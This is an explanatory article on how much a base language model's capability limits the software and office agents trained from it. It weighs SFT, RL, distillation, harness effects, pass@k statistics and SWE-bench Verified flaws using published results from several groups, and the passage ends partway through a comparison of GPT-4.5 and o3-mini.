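# How far a base model's capability limits the agents that can be trained from it

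## What is a base model, and what would it mean for it to cap an agent?

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining. It is a neural network that has learned from trillions of words of text to predict what comes next, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to act. An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. Developers usually build an agent by training a base model further and putting software around it.

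A company choosing which model to build on has to guess how much the base model will determine the agent's performance, and so does a government deciding whether to let developers publish strong models. People often say that "the base model caps the agent". That can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### From text predictor to agent

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text. It does not reliably answer questions, because in ordinary text a question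 is often followed by another question. Its training text also contained hardly any records of a program calling a tool and waiting for the result.

Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good model for seeing the proportions because the institute published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for the version with 32 billion weights.

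Mid-training keeps the same training task but changes the text. Olmo 3's mix of 100 billion tokens leans towards mathematics, code and question answering, and already includes some instructions and worked reasoning. Developers who want an agent use data closer to an agent's work. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of 65.4 billion tokens for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion weights. Reports of software bugs, paired with the code changes that fixed them, make up 41% of the mix, and whole code repositories make up 20%. Another 10% consists of trajectories, the full records of agents' attempts at tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists a larger run of 280 billion tokens on the same model and runs of up to 500 billion on the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

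Post-training covers everything after that, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model now learns to imitate finished answers or trajectories. It learns to answer instead of continuing the text, to write tool calls in the exact format the software requires, and to stop when the job is done. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team did two SFT runs of about 22 billion tokens each and merged the results into one model. Other models often write the examples, and training on their outputs is called distillation. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used the open model Kimi K3 to produce the worked solutions in mathematics and science, so part of what SFT added came from a different base model.

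In reinforcement learning (RL) the model makes its own attempts, and an automatic check usually decides which ones succeeded. NVIDIA trained a specialist agent this way, from which Nemotron 3.5 Super then learned. Each update used 64 tasks, drawn from command-line jobs, software repairs and searches, with 16 attempts per task and up to two hours for an attempt. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents, describe the widely used scheme behind such runs: it compares the reward of each attempt with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task, then makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less. A task on which all 16 attempts fail therefore teaches next to nothing. This is the plainest way in which a base model might hold an agent back, because RL of this kind can only reinforce a success that actually occurs. (Researchers dispute whether it does more than make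 such successes frequent.)

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, logged the computing time of every stage of Olmo 3. The final runs behind the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think divide like this:

| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Mid-training (two runs) | 100 billion each | 29,058 | 2.4% |
| Training on long documents | 100 billion | 23,497 | 1.9% |
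| SFT (two runs) | about 22 billion each | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | – | 661 | 0.1% |
| RL | about 18.7 billion | 95,900 | 7.9% |

The token counts through the long-document stage come from Ettinger and colleagues. Morrison and colleagues list 50 billion tokens for that stage instead of 100 billion.

Everything from SFT onward took about 9% of the computing time. That figure probably understates what an agent needs, because Olmo 3 Think's RL covered mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, but not tool use. Morrison and colleagues expect agent training to multiply the tokens per attempt, potentially by orders of magnitude. The 9% also counts only the final runs. With trials and failed runs included, for both sizes of Olmo 3, post-training accounts for about 21% of 8.3 million GPU-hours. Pretraining uses most of the compute by either measure, but a stage's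 share of compute is a poor guide to how much it contributes to performance.

The remaining component, the harness, is software and involves no training. A language model only emits text, so the harness finds the tool call in that text, runs it, and feeds the result back, repeating this until the model finishes or time runs out. With identical weights, an experimental version of Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 27.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, under a harness called Codex and 44.2% under another called Hermes. Running the finished model several times in parallel and having it check its own work raised its score on that benchmark from 62.7% to 71.9%, also without changing its weights. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a comparison between two papers that used different harnesses may be measuring the harnesses.

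Developers also use "base" more loosely than the definition above. Olmo 3 Base is the model after mid-training and training on long documents, and NVIDIA counts mid-training as part of pretraining. Before any post-training, Nemotron 3.5 Super also spent a trillion tokens learning to match the predictions of a larger model in the same family. So when a strong "base model" yields a strong agent, the base model may already have had some of the agent's training.

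### One attempt and many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task on only 2% of attempts (p = 2%), most users would conclude that it cannot do the task. But the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so pass@64 is about 73%. The model does produce solutions, but rarely. If training raised pass@1 from 2% to 73%, the change would look like a new skill to someone who had tried the base model once, and like better reliability to someone who had tried it 64 times. Much of the argument about base models is over whether such training adds a new skill or makes an existing one more reliable.

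The formula also gives the chance that RL will have at least one success to learn from. With 16 attempts at a task, that chance is 28% when p = 2% and below 2% when p = 0.1%.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average across tasks, and the average pass@1 doesn't determine it. For 100 tasks with an average pass@1 of 2%, pass@64 is 73% if the model has a 2% chance of solving each task per attempt, but only 2% if it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98. A run of failures also doesn't prove that the model has no chance of solving a task. With a 0.3% chance per attempt, it would still fail 1,000 attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

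Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before They Can Solve* that an untuned base model's pass@k on whole software tasks is typically zero, even for very large k, because the model cannot produce the sequence of well-formed tool calls that an agent harness requires. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have fixed the underlying bug.

### Three claims in one sentence

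The strongest reading of "the base model caps the agent" is a hard limit, a level of performance that no amount of post-training on a given base model would pass. One agent that passes the level refutes the claim, provided that someone stated the level in advance and derived it from something other than the agents' own results. Otherwise the level could be raised whenever a better agent appears. One candidate is the base model's own pass@k at some large k, on the theory that later training cannot produce an agent that solves what the base model never solves in a thousand attempts. Raw pass@k is already ruled out as a limit for whole agent tasks, since base models score about zero on them and agents trained from those models do not. Whether pass@k would be a limit if the base model were first made familiar with the task format remains open. The claim that some limit exists cannot be refuted,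 but it is not very interesting because any finite network has one.

A practical limit is the level of performance that post-training on a given base model reaches at a stated budget. Someone can refute a claimed limit by getting better results from the same base model without spending more. The claim depends partly on current training methods, so it can become outdated even if the base model doesn't change. It also needs evidence that training had stopped producing gains, such as scores that level off well before the budget runs out. Scores that are still rising when training ends mostly show that the run was short.

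The ranking effect is the tendency of stronger base models to yield stronger agents under the same post-training. It is a weaker claim and easier to test. Researchers can rank several base models by some measure other than agent scores, train them all identically, and check whether the resulting agents rank in the same order. An order that looked random or reversed would refute the claim, but a single exception would not. Finished models from different laboratories make a poorer test because their post-training differs as well as their pretraining.

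These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose the same training takes a weak base model from 5% to 50% and a strong one from 10% to 60%. The ranking effect holds, but each agent gained most of its score after pretraining, and the scores give no evidence of a ceiling. Or suppose a hard limit exists but lies far above what anyone can afford to reach. Then agents will only ever run into the practical limit.

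These claims affect whether a government could limit agents more by withholding strong base models than by certifying released models as tools. Under tool certification, the government officially approves a model for release because it does not act autonomously as released. Under withholding, developers do not publish a strong model's weights in any form that others could train further. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can train the model further, including into an agent that the developer never released.

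### The benchmarks, and what is wrong with one of them

Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp. Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs they must complete by typing commands into a computer's terminal, and the outcome is checked automatically. BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to verify, so it rewards persistent searching.

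SWE-bench Verified, the most cited of the three, consists of 500 software repairs from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a problem description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it, and the others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, three engineers per task, and removed the defective ones.

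They did not catch all the faulty tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a specific implementation detail. For example, one test imports a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description does not ask for. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, because the auditors chose tasks that a strong model found hard, but their findings mean that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are defective.

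The audit also found that some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description does not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentions that a later version of the software has that parameter. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test independently, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

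Faulty tests and leaked solutions distort the evidence on base models in different ways. Faulty tests compress the differences between scores at the top of the scale, where the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. They matter less for agents that solve a third of the tasks. Leaked solutions are the harder problem here. They would most likely enter a model's training through public code in the pretraining data, so a larger base model that memorised more of them could yield a higher-scoring agent that is no better at repairing software, and on a chart this would look exactly like a ranking effect. Comparisons between earlier and later stages of training on one base model are less affected because both versions share the same pretraining data, although post-training may still make a memorised fix easier to retrieve.

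## How much does agentic training add to a fixed open model?

Several research groups have used agentic training to teach already published open models to repair software, without changing the models' pretraining. Where the groups reported scores from before and after this training, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved in one attempt rose by 19 to 28 percentage points. These results are the best evidence that pretraining alone does not determine how good an agent a model can become.

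Most of the groups started from models already trained to follow instructions, and in one case to reason at length before acting, rather than from base models in the strict sense. Their gains therefore measure what agentic training adds to general post-training.

### Four large gains

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius (2025) started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion weights that solved 11.4% of the tasks. They selected 7,249 repairs from public Python projects and ran the model ten times on each. Fine-tuning it on 6,548 of its successful trajectories, while ignoring turns with malformed commands, raised its score to 20.5%.

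RL followed, again with ten attempts per task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the changed code passed the tests, minus a penalty if it ran for too many steps. The score reached 35.7% after the first stage. The second stage doubled the step limit and the amount of text the model could take in at once, and the score reached 39.0%. Some of that last increase may come from the test conditions, because the group also doubled the text limit when testing the final model. No stronger model supplied any of the trajectories. On newer repairs from May and June, which the group had kept out of training, the score rose from about 14.5% to 35.0% and 31.7% respectively, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

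Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained from Qwen3-32B by RL alone. Before this training, the model already had a "thinking" mode and solved 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent trained on 4,500 repair tasks, none from the projects in that benchmark, and made eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the code passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 updates, the agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The run took six days on 64 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, which is less than 1% of the GPU time used to pretrain the Olmo 3 model of the same size.

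Distillation produced a similar gain in a much smaller model. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B Instruct on 400,000 trajectories generated by Qwen 3 Coder, a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The small model's pass@1 rose from 4.0% to 26.8%, and its pass@100 from 25.1% to 60.2%.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined distillation with RL in *SWE-TRACE*. They had language models plant bugs in 77 code projects and kept 60,000 of the roughly 140,000 resulting tasks. Claude and an open model, MiniMax M2.5, then wrote example solutions. At each step, the model writing the solution proposed several actions, and a checker with access to the tests and the location of the repair picked the most useful one, which kept the examples short and direct. After fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen3-4B solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion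 of its 30 billion weights for each token, solved 59.2%. RL raised the scores to 38.9% and 63.5%. Its reward depended mainly on the tests, but also on a second model's rating of how sensibly the attempt had gone.

| Agent | Starting model | Before | Training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4% | SFT on its own successes, then RL | 39.0% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23% | RL | 42.2% |
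| Olmedo | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4.0% | Distillation | 26.8% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | not reported | Distillation, then RL | 38.9% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | not reported | Distillation, then RL | 63.5% |

The size of the gain is uncertain for the two SWE-TRACE models. The closest figure to a starting score for the smaller one is 4.0%, which Olmedo reports for a version of the same 4B model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent.

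Agentic training can raise a model's pass@1 in several ways. The model may learn the command format the harness expects, copy skills from a stronger teacher, come to do reliably what it previously did only occasionally, or become able to solve problems it could not solve before. We can't tell from a rise in pass@1 alone which of these contributed.

### How much of the gain is format?

Golubev and colleagues attribute their model's low starting score mainly to poor instruction following, which led to commands that the harness could not use. Formatting errors compound over a long task. If a repair takes 20 tool calls and one malformed call ruins it, a model that formats 80% of its calls correctly would finish about 1% of its attempts, and a model that formats 97% correctly would finish 54%. Real harnesses usually return an error and let the model continue, which reduces the effect, but formatting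 errors can still hide most of what a model can do.

This probably accounts for most of the increase from 11.4% to 20.5%, because the fine-tuning used only trajectories the model produced itself and so had no outside source of programming knowledge.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, reduced the format problem without training the model. Their method, ASAP, has the base model continue a document that looks like a log of someone working at a terminal, with headings for thoughts and tags around commands and their results. The first three steps come from another model's attempt at the same task. The base model then writes the next thought and command, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the log, and the process repeats. If the model tries to submit before editing any file, or repeats itself, it receives one short hint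 for each kind of mistake. An attempt ends after at most 30 steps.

Under this method, six open base models solved between 4.0% and 39.2% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, depending on the model and the harness. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a 2026 model with no post-training, had the best result and scored about as well as the 72-billion-weight model from Nebius did after all its training.

The format alone had a large effect. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 4.3% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, and 33.0% in the log format. This 28.7-point difference is slightly larger than the whole gain at Nebius. If someone had tested this model in JSON, trained it and reported a rise from 4% to 33%, the training might have taught it only the format.

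This is a reason to distrust gains measured from a near-zero score, but the size of the correction varies by model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base still solved only 7.4% of the tasks with the log format and one of the two harnesses, and 4.0% with the other. Format therefore explains little of the gap between that base model and the 63.5% that Han and colleagues reached with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The ASAP scores may also somewhat overstate what the base model can do alone. Without the three borrowed steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 24.0% of the sample instead of 33.0%. Qin and colleagues checked that those steps did not contain the solution, but the steps can still show the model which files look relevant, which helps with the task as well as the format. The researchers also checked whether the models had looked up answers online and flagged only 17 of 24,000 attempts, but that check cannot detect a fix that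 a model remembers from pretraining.

Agent data in pretraining probably raises these scores too. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. By the end of the second stage, 97% of its tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10.2% of the tasks. In the third stage, they added trajectory-like data and longer documents, and the score rose to 27.3%. The model edited code and ran tests much more often than before, while its formatting barely changed, so the improvement came from how it worked on the problem.

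The same study gives a rough idea of how much remains to be gained once the format is no longer in the way. The researchers fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples. The two that had started at about 7% gained about 12 points each. The two that had started at 21.9% and 34.2% gained about 3 points each. (These gains are probably a little too low, because the fine-tuned models no longer received the borrowed steps and hints.)

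However, a high starting score doesn't rule out a large gain from more extensive training. MiMo-V2.5 scored 37.7% as a base model and 74.0% in the post-trained version that its developer released. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 34.2% and 49.4%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the released models ran in the ordinary harness, while the base models ran under ASAP with its 30-step limit. Still, the harness alone is unlikely to explain MiMo-V2.5's 36-point difference.

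### What a stronger teacher adds

Both distilled agents' gains come partly from their teachers' pretraining. The results are therefore good evidence of what a fixed small model can become with a strong teacher, but much weaker evidence that the ability was already latent in the small model.

The students also stayed below their teachers. Olmedo reports 33.2% pass@1 and 67.4% pass@100 for the teacher, against 26.8% and 60.2% for the 4B student. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) reports 73.8% in mini-SWE-agent for MiniMax M2.5, one of the teachers for SWE-TRACE. The larger SWE-TRACE model scored 63.5% in the same harness. Two cases are not enough to establish that a teacher sets an upper limit, particularly as RL can continue after the imitation ends.

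RL added much less after distillation than without it. In SWE-TRACE, it added 1.1 points for the 4B model and 4.3 for the 30B model. When Han and colleagues rewarded only the test results, as most groups do, the 4B model's score fell from 37.8% to 36.2%. Together AI fine-tuned four variants of Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude and then tried RL on each, but none had improved after 100 iterations. The agent that scored 42.2% was trained with RL without this fine-tuning.

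At Nebius, by contrast, RL added 18.5 points after fine-tuning on the model's own attempts. A plausible explanation is that RL and imitation of a strong teacher correct many of the same weaknesses, such as malformed commands and failure to submit, so whichever comes first produces most of the gain. If so, adding up the gains that different papers report for the two methods would overstate their combined effect.

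### More reliable, or able to do more?

The Nebius results include both pass@1 and pass@10, which helps to separate gains in reliability from gains in the range of tasks solved. Before training, the model solved 31.0% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. After training, it solved 58.4% at least once in ten attempts, and 39.0% in an average single attempt. The gap between 31.0% and 39.0% means that at least 8% of the benchmark was tasks that the trained agent solved in a single attempt and the original model failed in all ten.

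The original model may still have been able to solve some of these tasks, since a model with a 3% chance of success per attempt fails all ten attempts about three-quarters of the time. Malformed commands would also lower pass@10 for reasons unrelated to programming ability.

The mini-coder results cover many more attempts. The original 4B model solved 25.1% of the tasks at least once in a hundred attempts, and the distilled one solved 60.2%. Some of the difference may still be due to format, but it is less likely here that the original model could already solve the extra tasks on rare attempts that the sample missed. A task with a 3% chance of success per attempt would go unsolved in a hundred attempts only about 5% of the time. Distillation seems to have made this model able to repair software it previously had almost no chance of repairing, which is unsurprising given that the teacher supplied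 thousands of worked repairs.

In *OPENFORGE RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what RL does after SFT by training agents for everyday office work, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 892 successful trajectories from MiniMax M2.5, then applied RL on 343 tasks. On the ClawEval benchmark, they measured how often one attempt succeeded, how often at least one of three did, and how often all three did.

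| Stage | All three succeed | One attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.3% | 26.1% | 39.8% |
| After SFT | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| After SFT and RL | 31.7% | 45.1% | 55.9% |

SFT did more to widen the range of tasks the agent could solve at all, adding 12.3 points in the last column. RL added only 3.8 points there but 10.0 in the first column, so it mainly made the agent succeed consistently on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

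These figures come from the benchmark's own simple harness, and the pattern did not hold in every harness. In Codex, which has more elaborate tools, RL raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 35.4% to 51.5%. The agent had much more to learn about working in Codex, and RL apparently enabled it to complete tasks that the fine-tuned agent rarely completed there. Even this one study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that RL only improves reliability.

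The researchers also compared 100 trajectories from the fine-tuned agent with 100 from the agent after RL. In a harness called ZeroClaw, general shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls as the agent used more specialized tools. In Codex, it more often read back its changes to confirm that they had worked, and it was more likely to use all the services when a task needed several. It also recovered from failed commands more often, although this remained its weakest skill.

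Qin and colleagues found a related pattern in software repair. After a failed test, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made another valid edit 31.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the released version. The base version explicitly submitted its work in 20.6% of attempts and the released version in 52.2%. The base models could already search, edit and test, but they often gave up, repeated themselves or never finished. Training that corrects these behaviours can turn many such failures into successes without teaching the model anything new about programming.

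Part of what agents learn is specific to one harness. Yu, Peng and colleagues trained one agent only in ZeroClaw and another on the same tasks in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. When they tested both in Codex, the agent trained only in ZeroClaw scored 4.6 points higher than the starting model, and the other scored 20.3 points higher. More than three quarters of the second agent's gain therefore came from training in Codex or from training in a greater variety of harnesses. A model's large gain in one harness may be much smaller in another.

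### When a few hundred examples are enough

The CodeArts team argues that if much of the gain consists of format and work habits, a model that already programs well shouldn't need many examples. The team tested this with a method called STITCH. A simple statistical model first discards trajectories that look unpromising. A language model then splits the rest into segments and scores them, and training uses only the segments with important reasoning, decisions or code changes. For Python, this left 752 examples. The team tested the result on SWE-bench Verified and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts.

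| Starting model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | STITCH | Gain with STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% | 16.8 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion weights) | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% | 6.2 points |
| GLM-4.7 (355 billion weights) | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 (230 billion weights) | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 2.0 points |

A gain of 16.8 points from 752 examples is hard to attribute to new programming knowledge. The model already specialized in code, and the team reports that training made it much more likely to write runnable commands and somewhat more likely to finish and submit its work. The shrinking gains further down the table fit this explanation, since developers had presumably already trained the larger models to do these things.

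These results are also consistent with the benchmark leaving little room for improvement. At least 16% of its tasks are defective, so a model at 74% has little left to gain. On a benchmark of Java repairs, where MiniMax M2.5 started at 37.5% in the team's own harness, training on 391 examples raised its score by 6.3 points.

The clearest complication for the argument is ArkTS, a programming language Huawei developed for its HarmonyOS operating system. Little public ArkTS code exists, so the model can have seen only a little of it in pretraining. GLM-4.7 gained just 1.6 points in Python, but after training on 924 ArkTS examples, the share of its projects that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, and the share that also appeared to do what the user had asked rose from 31.5% to 44.1%. This small dataset probably taught the model something it lacked. But ArkTS is a stricter relative of TypeScript,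 a common language, so the model may have needed to learn only the differences.

The evidence supports the more modest claim that a few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough when a model already has most of the underlying skill. It does not show whether they would fail on a model without that skill. The CodeArts team did not test any model below 30 billion parameters, and Olmedo used 400,000 trajectories for the 4B model but does not report trying fewer. The closest to a direct test is Together AI's attempt at RL on two other collections of software tasks, where a large share of tasks often produced no successful attempts and the model improved little.

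### The same training on a 4B and a 30B model

Using the same pipeline, data and harness, Han and colleagues got 38.9% from the 4B model and 63.5% from the 30B model, a difference of 24.6 points. These results are weak support for their conclusion that how developers train and guide a software agent "matters at least as much as raw parameter count".

The paper's own improvements raised scores by much less. Choosing better actions for the training examples added 4.2 points for the 4B model and 2.8 for the 30B model, compared with ordinary SFT. Adding the rating of each attempt to the RL reward added 2.7 and 2.4 points, compared with a reward based only on test results. Having a model compare possible actions while the agent was working added 1.8 and 7.7 points. With all of these improvements, the 4B model reached 40.7%, while the 30B model scored 56.4% after ordinary SFT alone.

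Larger models also scored higher in other training pipelines. Han and colleagues list SWE-Master, a competing method, at 33.4% with a 4B model and 61.4% with a 32B model, although the two models come from different generations. In the mini-coder project, a 1.7B student model reached 18.6% and a 4B student reached 26.8% after training on the same trajectories.

The claim is more plausible if "how developers train" means thorough agentic training compared with little or none. The trained 4B model outscored several much larger models that had received only their developers' general training, including gpt-oss-120b, which scored 26.0% in the same harness. It also matched Nebius's 72-billion-weight agent, which was built on an older generation of model and trained without a teacher.

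The difference is even larger between two agents trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model solved 19.6% of the tasks after light fine-tuning by Qin and colleagues, and 63.5% after the full SWE-TRACE pipeline. The two agents share the same pretraining, yet the 44-point difference between them exceeds the difference between the 4B and 30B models. The comparison favors SWE-TRACE, because the lighter training was never meant to get the highest score, started from the base model itself and used a different harness. Even so, 19.6% was far below the practical limit of that base model.

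Comparisons between papers are also imprecise. Olmedo reports a score of 33.2% for Qwen 3 Coder 30B in mini-SWE-agent, while the CodeArts team reports 26.6% for the same model in the same harness. Given that 6.6-point gap, SWE-TRACE's 2.1-point lead over SWE-Master's 32B agent is very weak evidence of a real difference. A gap of that size could not account for differences of 25 or 44 points.

Parameter count is a poor measure of what a base model brings to agentic training. The 30B model in SWE-TRACE uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model, so its advantage does not come from more computation per token. A newer, smaller base model can also outperform an older, larger one. Under ASAP in the SWE-agent harness, Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 21.9% of the tasks, while the older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 7.4%. After the same fine-tuning, the smaller model still led by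 24.6% to 19.6%. Showing that training matters more than parameter count therefore would not show that it matters more than the base model's capability.

The 4B model shows some signs of a practical limit. RL added only about one point after distillation, and guided choice of actions added less than two. But SWE-TRACE's result was 5.5 points above what SWE-Master had reached with Qwen3-4B, so better data and rewards were still raising the limit, though it remained far below the 30B model's score.

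## What do successive models from the large laboratories show?

Large laboratories can spend far more on agentic training than most of the research groups in the previous section, and they release new models every few months. Some pairs of models differ mainly in post-training and others mainly in pretraining, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment on how much the base model matters. Laboratories rarely disclose everything that changed between two models, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't say which base model a product uses.

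### DeepSeek's R1 and its successors

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, kept its base model nearly fixed across three releases in 2025. It post-trained R1 (January) and R1-0528 (May) from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using more computing power for R1-0528. Before making V3.1 (August), it continued pretraining that base on about 840 billion more tokens, with many more long documents, which changed the base.

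In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published scores for all three on the same tests. CVE-Bench and Cybench are agent tasks in cybersecurity. MMLU-Pro and MMMLU test broad academic knowledge, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the last two tests consist of contest mathematics problems.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Change in odds, R1 to R1-0528 |
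|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | × 2.4 |
| Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | × 2.7 |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | × 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | × 1.2 |
| MMMLU | 82.7% | 81.9% | 82.2% | × 0.9 |
| GPQA | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% | × 1.6 |
| SMT 2025 | 75.0% | 87.6% | 86.2% | × 2.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% | × 2.0 |

The last column compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a model at 87% has less room to gain points than a model at 25%. A rise from 75.0% to 87.6%, for example, more than doubles the odds, from 3 to about 7.

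R1 and R1-0528 were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but agent scores rose much more than knowledge scores from the first to the second. R1 solved 25% of SWE-bench Verified. Within four months, R1-0528 scored 19 points higher, while its MMLU-Pro score was only 1.5 points above R1's and its MMMLU score was slightly lower. The gap is still large when the scores are converted to odds, so the knowledge tests' high starting scores don't explain it. R1's 25% was therefore not the limit for agents trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

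But the gain extended beyond agent tasks. Measured in odds, contest mathematics improved about as much as software repair, and GPQA, which requires reasoning as well as facts, rose by almost 9 points. The scores that depend most on recall barely changed. The extra post-training seems to have made the model better at working through long problems, which helps with agent tasks as much as with proofs, without adding much factual knowledge. Better tool-call formatting may also explain part of the rise in agent scores.

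The step to V3.1 is harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified rose by another 10 points and Cybench by 4.5, while the knowledge scores stayed flat and GPQA dropped by 2 points. New post-training could explain the gains, but so could the extra pretraining on long documents, because an agent's record of its own work can become very long. That pretraining evidently did not help by teaching the model more of the facts that MMLU-Pro tests.

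Before V3.2, DeepSeek continued pretraining to adapt the model to a method that processes long texts with less computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 85.0% on MMLU-Pro and 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench score is 18 points higher than V3.1's, but most of that difference probably arises because CAISI tested V3.1 and DeepSeek tested V3.2. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 71.3% on the same benchmark in DeepSeek's table and 56.2% in CAISI's. If CAISI's conditions lowered V3.2's score by the same 15 points, it would score about 58%, only 3 points above V3.1.

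The harness can affect scores even more than that. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 52.4% for V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified, with the tasks adapted to Terminus 2, a general command-line harness. That score is 20.7 points below DeepSeek's own figure, a larger gap than the improvement from R1 to R1-0528.

### GPT-4.5 and the models that overtook it

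GPT-4.5 probably had a larger base than o3-mini but less of the relevant post-training. OpenAI released both models in early 2025. It confirmed that GPT-4.5, which came out in February, was its largest language model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. GPT-4.5 answered directly, whereas o3-mini, released a few weeks earlier, was a reasoning model trained with RL to write out a long line of thought before answering.

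Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* lists scores for both models and the older GPT-4o. The table also includes false-answer rates reported by Data Phoenix for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, false answers (lower is better) | 37.1% | 59.8% | 80.3% |
| MMMLU | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
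| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 scored far higher than o3-mini on factual questions but solved far fewer of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the factual scores reflect pretraining, post-training more than made up for o3-mini's weaker base model on this benchmark.

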